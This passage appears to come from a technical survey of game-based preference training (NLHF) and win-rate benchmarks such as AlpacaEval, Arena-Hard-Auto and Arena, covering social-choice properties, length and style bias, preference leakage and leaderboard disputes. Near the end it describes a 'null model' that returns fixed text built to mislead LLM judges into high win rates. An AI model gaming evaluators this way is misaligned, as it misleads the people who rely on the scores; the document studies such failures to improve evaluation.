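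The equilibrium does better when a minority cares intensely. Suppose the people who rank C first get a utility of 1 from C and almost nothing from A or B, while everyone else gets 0.1 from their first choice, 0.05 from their second and 0 from their third. Always writing A now gives an average utility of about 0.045, and the equilibrium gives about 0.134. The votes are the same in both cases, so a developer who has only comparisons can't tell which case applies. Choosing the equilibrium protects against neglecting an intense minority, but it gives up some utility if there isn't one.

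### Odd results from the equilibrium

A lottery may be fair to a population, but each user sees only one response drawn from it. In the 45/30/25 population, a random user gets their favourite response 35.5% of the time from the equilibrium policy and 45% of the time from a policy that always writes A. The equilibrium policy may also give conflicting answers to someone who asks the same question twice.

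The proportions are also hard to defend. C gets 40% although it has the lowest average win rate and the fewest people rank it first. Smith consistency does not require these proportions. If the payoff depended only on which response had the majority, not on the size of that majority, the equilibrium would give each response one third and still be Smith consistent.

A response's share of the equilibrium can even fall when more people prefer it. Suppose 45% of people rank A > B > C, 4% rank B > A > C, 26% rank B > C > A and 25% rank C > A > B. The equilibrium gives A 54%. If the 4% switch to ranking A first, A's share falls to 50%. The switch widens A's majority over B, which raises C's share in a three-way cycle like this one. Voting theorists call this a failure of monotonicity, and Borda does not have it.

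### Majorities that take everything

These oddities arise only when there is no Condorcet winner. When there is one, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if almost half of people prefer another. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses with almost equal support. If 50.1% of people prefer one of them, a model trained with either RLHF or NLHF without a penalty gives that response every time. If a few people change their minds and the majority shifts, the trained model always gives the other response instead.

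Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF preserves minority preferences because a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. That conclusion depends on their model of how people rank responses. If real preferences contain as few cycles as the stricter tests of LLM judges found, the equilibrium will often be a single response, and minority preferences won't be represented.

A policy that always argues the view held by 50.1% of people may be harmless, or even desirable, on a factual question, but it represents the public badly on a question such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

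An alternative goal is preference matching, in which the policy's odds of writing one response rather than another equal people's odds of preferring it. If people were split 51–49 between two responses, the policy would write them in that same ratio. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's score.

Shi and colleagues consider games in which the payoff is a smooth function of the preference between two responses and is fixed when both players write the same response. They prove that no such payoff makes the matching policy the only equilibrium for every possible set of preferences. There is an exception if the payoff may depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is extremely large and unknown.

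The theorem concerns games without a penalty. Ordinary RLHF can match preferences when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Its exact solution is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, this is the matching policy. So the game is not the only method that can produce diverse answers.

### Sharing probability in proportion to support

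Kim and colleagues propose aiming instead to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. The simplest rule that does this is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and outputs that person's favourite response.

Pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify what share of people favours each response. Suppose half of a population ranks A > B > C and the other half ranks C > B > A. Every pair splits evenly, and the favourites are A and C. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks B > A > C and the other half ranks C > A > B, but the favourites are then B and C.

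Comparisons do set an upper limit. Anyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people cannot exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). Kim and colleagues therefore use

π(y) = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

In the 45/30/25 population, the lowest win rates are 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. These add up to one, so the policy's probabilities match the three groups' shares exactly. The formula is less precise when many responses are nearly tied. With ten responses and every pair tied, the lowest win rates add up to five, and the formula guarantees only that each response gets at least a fifth of its proper share.

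No rule can guarantee every group some share and also be Condorcet consistent, because a Condorcet-consistent rule must always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from the first goal to the second. At the Condorcet-consistent end, the policy always writes the response with the highest worst-case win rate, as the Leader does when the players take turns.

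A test of the trade-off used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and NLHF beat a random choice of film 77.8% and 77.1% of the time, but both gave zero probability to some people's favourites. The proportional policy won only 59.9% of comparisons, but every film got at least 49% of its proper share.

The evidence from language models is thinner. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an invented survey about favourite colours. The proportional version beat the original model 61.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for DPO, and the worst-served group got about 9% of its proper share instead of almost nothing. On ordinary instructions the differences were much smaller, and the results relied on GPT-4.1's estimates of which group each answer suited. The comparison did not include a Nash-trained language model.

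Proportionality also has drawbacks. If a quarter of annotators prefer a false answer, a proportional policy gives it a quarter of the time. The rule also depends only on first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second gets little credit. On average, users of the 45/30/25 policy see their favourite 35.5% of the time, no more often than with the equilibrium. All of these rules give everyone the same policy. Developers could instead show several views or adapt answers to the user, although Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers may reinforce what people already believe.

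### The effect of the KL penalty

Most of these strengths and weaknesses apply to the game without a penalty. Liu and colleagues derive their results for a penalty that shrinks to zero, and a realistic penalty can give a very different result. Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, and the reference policy produces each response half the time. The regularised equilibrium produces the majority's choice 52.5% of the time with a penalty of 0.1, 73% with 0.01 and 99.995% with 0.001.

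The penalty therefore protects the minority here, but only because the reference policy happens to be balanced. If the reference policy produced the majority's choice only 10% of the time, the equilibrium policy with a penalty of 0.1 would produce it 11% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to penalties because they pull the result towards a model that nobody chose for its values.

The distortion guarantee holds in a weaker form for the regularised equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues compare this equilibrium only with policies that are no further from the reference policy than it is. They prove that it is guaranteed the same share as before (39% for β = 5 in their notation) of the best average utility among those policies. A strong penalty makes this easy to satisfy, because the equilibrium stays close to the reference policy and is compared only with policies that are also close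 to it.

### Honest and representative votes

The theory also assumes that people report what they really prefer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that people affected by a system have a reason to misreport their preferences if doing so shifts the system toward what they want. In the monotonicity example, if the 4% really rank A first, they can raise A's share from 50% to 54% by claiming to prefer B.

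In the film experiment, NLHF was harder to manipulate than RLHF, but not immune. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional rule. Paid contractors who will never use the model have little reason to lie, so the risk of manipulation is probably greater when the feedback comes from users.

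Random dictatorship removes people's incentive to misreport their preferences, because a person's report matters only if that person is drawn, and an honest report then gives them the result they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for models whose effect on each person is a weighted sum of known features. However, the method requires data on each person's preferences, and most preference datasets pool everyone's comparisons.

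Even if annotators vote honestly, the equilibrium is unbeaten only according to them, and InstructGPT had about 40 annotators. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee covers the population from which the annotators are a random sample, and it assumes unlimited comparisons. With limited data, the error term is inversely proportional to the probability of sampling the rarest response, which is close to zero for a language model.

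## What does a win rate measure?

A win rate, like the equilibrium, depends on who judges the responses. It also depends on the opponent and the prompts. Changing any of the three can change the result a lot, even if the model stays the same:

- Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a Llama 3.1 8B model after three rounds of DNO. The model won 48% of comparisons with GPT-4o but 75% with GPT-4-0613, an older OpenAI model.
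- Dubois and colleagues measured the length-controlled win rate of Claude 3 Opus against GPT-4 Turbo. It was 40.4% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 47.5% with Mistral Large.
- Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons on writing prompts and 40% on coding prompts. Its win rate is 64% if four fifths of the prompts are about writing, and 46% if four fifths are about coding.

### Fixed and moving opponents

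In NLHF, the payoff is a win rate against an opponent that changes with the policy, whereas a benchmark usually keeps one opponent. The best policy against a fixed opponent may be far from the equilibrium, even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the population split 50/5/45, A is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always writes A. Against an opponent that always writes C, A wins 55% of the time and B wins 95%, so the best policy always writes B. A higher score on a benchmark with one opponent therefore isn't evidence that a policy is closer to the equilibrium.

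### The win-rate theorem

Researchers could score a model on preference data in many other ways, such as its average reward or its training loss. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, for a given opponent, set of prompts and preference function, only a form of win rate satisfies two conditions:

1. The score respects the preferences. If there is one prompt, and the model and its opponent each always write the same response to it, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response.
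2. The score respects how often each response appears. If a model follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the first policy's score plus 0.7 times the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

To prove this, we use the second condition to split any evaluation into cases with one prompt and one pair of responses, weighting each case by its probability. By the first condition, the score in each case is h(P), where P is the preference probability and h is some increasing function. The total is therefore the average of h(P(y ≻ y'|x)), which is the ordinary win rate if h leaves P unchanged.

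The theorem doesn't determine which h to use, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on each of two prompts, while another wins 99% of the time on the first and 15% on the second. The first model has the higher average win rate, 60% to 57%. If h converts probabilities to log-odds, the second model has the higher average, 1.43 to 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry model, average log-odds and average reward differ only by a constant, so the expected reward in RLHF is also a form of win rate.

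The DPO loss does not meet the conditions. It measures how well a policy ranks the two responses in each pair in a dataset, including responses the policy would almost never write. An update can lower the loss by improving those rankings, yet also lower the win rate by making the policy more likely to write some bad response that is not in the data. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using something other than the loss to choose between saved versions of a model.

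The worst-case win rate, which NLHF maximises, also fails the second condition. To meet it in the 45/30/25 population, the equilibrium mixture would have to score 35.5%, the weighted average of its three responses' worst cases, but the mixture's worst case is 50%. The theorem supports measuring a win rate against a stated opponent, but it doesn't justify preferring the policy with the best worst case.

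The theorem also does not show that the preferred response is the better one. The proof takes the preference function as given, so it holds equally for a careful expert and for a judge that always picks the longer response. With the second judge, the two conditions require the score to reward length. Zhang and Ranganath limit their conclusion to evaluation from preference data alone, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid checking facts or running a program's code, which add other information.

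### How the main benchmarks work

Dubois and colleagues say the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0 represent what people typed into a public demonstration of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The instructions are mostly short, averaging 165 characters according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. AlpacaEval puts the tested model's response and GPT-4 Turbo's in random order before the judge compares them.

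Model judges are attractive because they are cheaper than human labellers. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* lists $5.50 per 1,000 comparisons for one version of the GPT-4 Turbo judge, and $300 for human labellers.

Arena-Hard-Auto has a similar design but harder prompts. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the original version has 500 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed opponent, GPT-4-0314. GPT-4 rates each comparison on a five-level scale, so a narrow win can count for less than a clear one.

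Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses human votes. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models, reads both responses and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts a win rate:

P(model 1 beats model 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points implies a win rate of 64%. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, so its ratings cannot represent a cycle in which model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

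| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 fixed | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (original) | 500 fixed | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 | Score from five-level verdicts |
| Arena | Chosen by users | Another anonymous model | The user | Elo rating |

### Their condition in late 2026

The standard AlpacaEval 2.0 test is no longer generally available. It uses a GPT-4 Turbo preview from November 2023 as both judge and opponent, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that access to this model ended on 26 March 2026. Researchers can still use the opponent's responses, which are saved with the benchmark, but they need a different judge. Klu notes that the official leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024 and that scores from a different judge are not comparable with it.

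The replacement judges are temporary too. AlpacaEval added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, and Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down both on 14 January 2027. It will also shut down GPT-5-mini, the main judge in the MNPO experiments, on 11 December 2026.

Researchers kept using AlpacaEval 2.0 until shortly before its judge became unavailable. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, preprint dated 2 February 2026) used it as the main test of a new variant of DPO. Most published results for game-based training also come from this benchmark. They are still useful for comparing methods within a paper, but new methods are hard to add to the comparison without the judge.

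The model that Arena-Hard-Auto originally used as its opponent was shut down on the same day as AlpacaEval's judge. Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena better maintained than AlpacaEval. Arena still adds new models, and its *Leaderboard Overview* ranks 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for letting some companies test models privately and giving companies unequal access to its data.

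### The length-controlled win rate

When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it beat its own ordinary responses 64.3% of the time. When they asked it to be concise, it won only 22.9% of the time. The length-controlled (LC) win rate removes the estimated effect of length with a logistic regression:

P(model wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

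Here m is the tested model and b is the opponent. The formula has three terms:

- θ_m − θ_b is the model's overall advantage over the opponent.
- φ · tanh(Δ/s) is the effect of length. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a response that is one standard deviation longer adds 0.76φ, and one that is three longer adds only 0.995φ.
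- (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x allows for the prompt. γ_x measures how difficult the prompt is for the opponent, and the ψ values set how much this matters for the tested model.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the formula to the results of all models on the leaderboard to estimate γ_x for each prompt.
2. Keep those values and fit the other parameters to the judge's verdicts on the tested model.
3. Set the length term to zero and recalculate the win probability for each prompt.
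4. Average these probabilities over the 805 prompts.

Suppose the model's advantage is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and the prompt term is zero. The length term is 0.61, so the formula gives a win probability of σ(0.21) = 55%. Without the length term, it gives σ(−0.4) = 40%.

On the real leaderboard, the adjustment narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6%. It also reversed some rankings. A Mistral model trained with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, but its responses were almost twice as long. After the adjustment, Claude led 40.4% to 30.0%.

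The method needs some responses that are about as long as the opponent's. If nearly all are much longer, the length term is almost the same for every prompt, and the regression can't separate it from the model's overall advantage. A small penalty in the fitting procedure keeps φ low, so part of the benefit of length may then remain in the adjusted score. This could matter for the Mistral model that Tsai and colleagues trained, whose responses averaged 7,506 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4 Turbo on the official leaderboard. They say they did not check whether the adjustment works for such long responses.

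The main evidence for LC win rates is their agreement with Chatbot Arena. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues ranked 38 models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between LC win rates and Arena rankings, up from 0.94 for raw win rates. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't show that a five-point gain with the judge corresponds to an equal gain with human raters. The result also applies only to GPT-4 Turbo as judge and opponent, a limitation that Tsai and colleagues acknowledge in their own use of GPT-4o.

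How closely AlpacaEval matches the Arena ranking also depends on which models are compared. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared AlpacaEval with a style-adjusted Arena ranking for 20 models. The correlation was 0.95 when AlpacaEval controlled for length and 0.81 when it did not.

### Rankings change with the opponent

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of opponent affects the ranking. They compared all 20 models with each other on the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and then used each model in turn as the fixed opponent, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in a given pair of rankings.

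Cycles between whole models were not the cause. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on single prompts sometimes formed cycles, but these mostly disappeared when the verdicts were averaged across prompts. Xu and colleagues found no three models that beat each other in a cycle when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, but they found a few when it saw each pair in only one random order.

Rankings by win rate can change with the opponent even without a cycle. Suppose X beats Y 52% of the time, X beats Z 60% of the time and Y beats Z 65% of the time. X beats both of the others, so it ranks first when X or Y is the opponent. But if Z is the opponent, Y ranks first because it beats Z more often than X does.

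The 20% figure overstates the problem, because a model fails this test if it moves by a single place in any of the 20 rankings, and sampling error alone can swap two similar models. Still, the choice of opponent can change which training method scores higher. When Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the opponent, one round of DNO had an LC win rate of 39.0%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. With GPT-4-0613 as the opponent, ordinary DPO scored higher, at 66.4% to DNO's 61.4%.

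### Tournaments

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models in a round-robin tournament, to avoid relying on one opponent. They fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results and convert its scores to Elo ratings.

Comparing every pair of 20 models on 805 prompts takes 152,950 comparisons, because there are 190 pairs. Comparing 19 of the models with the remaining one as a fixed opponent takes 15,295. Xu and colleagues also asked the judge twice for each order of the two responses to reduce noise, which raises the tournament's total to about 612,000 calls.

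Their alternative, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), needs fewer comparisons because it works like a binary search. After a new model plays an opponent, the software estimates the model's strength and picks a next opponent of similar strength. The table shows the cost of adding the 100th model to a leaderboard.

| Design | Opponents | Comparisons on 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 1 | 805 |
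| SWIM | 7 | 5,635 |
| Round-robin | 99 | 79,695 |

SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full tournament did, so the extra comparisons seem to add little.

The improvement over a fixed opponent is also modest. With length control, the round-robin tournament raised the Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking, which depends on how many pairs of models both rankings put in the same order, from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, this means the number of pairs ordered differently from Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. Length control made a much larger difference, since the fixed-opponent ranking had 35 such pairs without it.

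A model's tournament rating also depends on which other models take part. If many of them have the same weakness, a model that exploits it will get a higher rating. This is similar to the 45/30/25 population, where adding copies of C changed which response had the highest average win rate.

### Sampling error with 805 prompts

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of what people might ask, so another sample would give a somewhat different win rate. If every comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

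√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 805, the standard error is 1.76 percentage points. Tsai and colleagues report standard errors of up to 1.9 points for their raw win rates. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. Their best Llama model had 388 wins, 416 losses and one tie against GPT-4o, a result too close to distinguish from an even match. Halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts.

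If two models' win rates each have a standard error of 1.76 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a gap of less than five points could easily be chance.

A paired comparison can be more precise because both models answer the same prompts. It uses the difference between the two results on each prompt, which removes much of the variation that arises because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose two models get the same result on 605 prompts, the first does better on 120 and the second does better on 80. The first model leads by 5.0 points. If the errors were independent, this lead would be 2.0 standard errors, but the paired standard error is only 1.75 points, so the lead is 2.8 standard errors. Tsai and colleagues did not make paired comparisons, though these might have settled some of the smaller differences in their results.

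AlpacaEval's software also prints a standard error for the LC win rate, which was at most 0.26 points in their evaluations. Tsai and colleagues warn that this number describes the fit of the regression and leaves out sampling error, so it makes small differences look much more certain than they are. Researchers could estimate the sampling error by recalculating the LC win rate on many random samples of 805 prompts, each drawn from the original set with repeats allowed.

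Repeating an experiment on the same prompts does not show whether the result would hold on other prompts. MNPO's one-point lead over INPO on AlpacaEval was stable over three runs, but all three used the same 805 prompts.

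## How well do win-rate benchmarks measure quality?

A benchmark is valid if a higher score means better responses for the people and tasks its user cares about. A win rate measured on thousands of prompts is very precise, but it isn't a valid measure of quality if the judge always picks the longer response, because it then measures length. Validity also depends on the purpose, so a win rate on short everyday questions may help someone choose a general chatbot without showing which model can prepare a tax return.

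Evidence that a win-rate benchmark measures quality can come from agreement with people's choices, from scores that stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes, and from success in predicting results on other tasks. A benchmark can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, if people like long answers, a judge that rewards length will agree with them, but developers can still raise their scores by padding.

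### Agreement with people

Win rates do best on agreement with Arena's ranking of models. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled (LC) win rates, which means that a typical model is about two places away from its Arena position. The correlation for raw win rates was 0.94, which would put it almost four places away. The improvement from length control is not certain, since their bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar correlation of 0.967 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena's ranking on hard prompts.

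These figures are less useful for judging a training method. The AlpacaEval leaderboard runs from Alpaca 7B, at a 5.9% LC win rate, to models around 50%, and almost any sensible judge would correctly rank models that far apart. Papers on preference training usually compare versions of one model that are a few points apart. A benchmark could rank the leaderboard well and still get most of these close comparisons wrong.

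A benchmark that agrees with Arena may reproduce its voters' mistakes. Dubois and colleagues call Arena's ranking a "silver standard" and warn that internet users may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

A bias that people share can still distort a benchmark once developers optimise for it. AlpacaEval's designers at first did not correct for the judge's length bias, because the people in their data had similar biases. But developers could exploit the judge's bias much further than people would probably have allowed. When Dubois and colleagues added the correction, open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings. This is consistent with their developers having exploited the bias, but doesn't prove it.

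### Length

The LC win rate still depends on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to obey word limits, then ran AlpacaEval 2.0 with different limits. The same model's LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Part of this may be a real difference in quality, because a very short answer leaves out useful detail. But a developer could gain several points just by finding the best length, while MNPO's lead over INPO on this benchmark was about one point.

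The length adjustment is least reliable when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the opponent's. AlpacaEval does not check for this, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues note in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), and they suspect that it inflated one of their own results. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 8B model on answers from a stronger model made its responses 1,883 characters longer and raised its length-controlled (LC) win rate by 7.0 points. Its score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, rose by 2.5 points. Their best model on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 points on that benchmark and 5.1 points in LC win rate, while its responses grew by 520 characters.

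Very long answers do not always help, however. Another of their runs added 12,669 characters per response and lost 22.3 LC points.

An ablation by Tsai and colleagues depends almost entirely on the adjustment. They compared their full DNO procedure with a variant that always treated the teacher's response as the winner:

| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 characters |
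| Teacher always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 characters |

The raw win rates are the same, so the full procedure's advantage of almost nine points comes entirely from the regression. If a judge favours long answers, the adjustment should lower the score of a model that writes them, but here it slightly raised the score of the version with the longer answers. This may be because some very long responses rambled and lost, and the regression attributed those losses to length and removed them.

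### Style and position

Confident, wordy or flattering phrasing can also win comparisons, as the rewriting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues showed. Larger judges were not reliably more stable. Among Llama judges, the rewrites reversed 38% of pairwise preferences for the 70-billion-parameter model and 33% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Among Qwen judges, they reversed 32% for the larger model and 38% for the smaller one.

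In the test with equally good answers, the judges still tended to prefer the more assertive or wordier answer, even though the prompt instructed them to consider only the formatting rules and ignore length.

Randomising the order of the two responses, as AlpacaEval does, reduces the harm from position bias because neither model then benefits on average. The bias still pulls win rates towards 50%, so a real difference between two models looks smaller than it is. Suppose a judge picks the first response regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons, and in the rest prefers a certain model 70% of the time. That model's measured win rate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%.

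### Self-preference and preference leakage

LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference or egocentric bias. Even if no model judges itself, a judge may still favour a model that was trained on the judge's output or that of a related model, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage.

To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, making each copy a "student" of the model that wrote its training data. The three large models then judged the students in pairs.

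The leakage score for a pair of judges measures how much better each judge's student does with its own teacher than with the other judge. For each student, it takes the win rate from the student's own teacher, subtracts the average of the two judges' win rates, and divides by that average. It then averages the two students' results. If each judge prefers its own student 60% of the time, each student gets 60% from its teacher and 40% from the other judge. The average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

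For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. In a symmetric case, that means each judge prefers its own student about 62% of the time. The score is not the number of percentage points that leakage adds to a win rate. The next table shows how this pair's score fell as the link between the judge and the training data weakened.

| Connection between the judge and the student's training | Average leakage score |
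|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same family and series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The familiar figure of about 24% comes from one pair of judges. The averages were 16% to 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o with Llama. The mean over all six combinations of students and judges is about 15%. The low scores don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the score measures only differences between judges and would also be close to zero if both favoured the same irrelevant features.

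Style seems to account for much of the effect. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses without changing their meaning, and replaced the Gemini judge with the newer Gemini 2.0. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic habits, and to 9.8% when it removed formatting habits. The judges did not seem to recognise their students' responses, since they guessed no better than chance. A small trained classifier, however, identified which of three students had written a response 82% of the time.

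This matters for game-based training because one model often has several roles. In the study by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated the candidates, judged the final comparisons and was one of the opponents. In each round, a GPT-4o response was the winner in between 23% and 67% of the new training pairs. Their setup therefore lies somewhere between the first and last rows of the table.

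With Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator, the student's LC win rate rose by 8.4 points, compared with 13.6 when GPT-4o was the annotator. The difference could mean that GPT-4o gives better ratings, or that a GPT-4o judge favours a student trained on GPT-4o's ratings. Since GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A judge's bias towards itself and its student models is harder to see on public leaderboards. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0 with Arena and found that AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge ranked itself one position higher than Arena did. It ranked three versions of Vicuna, an open model that they class as a student of GPT-4, an average of 1.33 positions higher. Four models are too few for a general estimate.

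### A constant response that wins

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most extreme failure. The researchers built a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same irrelevant text, designed to mislead the judge. It had an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and also scored near or above the best real models on Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions.

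A high win rate is not sufficient evidence of quality, even with length control, because a response that helps nobody can get one. Keeping the benchmark's prompts secret is not enough to prevent this, because Zheng and colleagues developed such a response without using those prompts and it still got a high win rate on them.

The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training discovers such tricks, or that any published model used one. Anyone who read a few of the null model's answers would notice the problem at once. But Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a language model to write less obvious cheating answers, so a quick reading may not always catch them.

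### Human votes

Arena's votes come from people, so they avoid the faults specific to LLM judges. But Arena and its critics have long disputed whether its ranking is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, whose authors include staff of the AI company Cohere, covers about two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Its main criticism is that Arena let developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

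Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result because each score contains some luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052. Arena replied, correctly, that this gap is within the margin of error, since the margins were about 20 points each way. But if a company tested 27 identical copies with margins that wide, the best would score about 22 points too high on average.

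The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a win rate from 50% to 51.6%, and says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

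Arena is probably right that luck alone has a small effect on a model with many votes. But in a second experiment in the paper, two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if voters recognise the better model, but choosing the version with the highest score would also select for whatever else voters like.

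The two sides also disagree about access to data. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% and that the critics had counted only a fraction of them. Adding the paper's 8.9% for fully open-source models to the 29.7% gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so most of the disagreement is over what "open" means. Arena says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

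Access to Arena's data matters if training on it raises scores without making a model better in general. In the paper's experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training set from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the result does not show that human votes would change as much. That objection is fair for claims about Arena, but the experiment is still good evidence against treating an Arena-Hard score as a measure of general quality.

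In response to the criticism, Arena promised to state that every developer may test several versions, and to mark models it has retired. It also said that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The critics had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores.

Even a fair vote measures only what voters notice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, rather than how well models perform long tasks with real consequences. It infers this from Arena's design and the distortions reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Neither paper tests how often voters choose a wrong answer over a correct one, so the size of this problem is unknown.

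Votes also barely separate the strongest models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. This 39-point gap implies that voters prefer the first to the 22nd only 56% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 entered the ranking that week with 1503 points, the same score as the older Claude Opus 4.6. All these models may answer everyday questions about equally well, or voters may be unable to see the differences.

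Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service sells performance analyses to model developers, and that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. These sales give Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, although neither article reports that this has affected a ranking.

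### Predicting performance elsewhere

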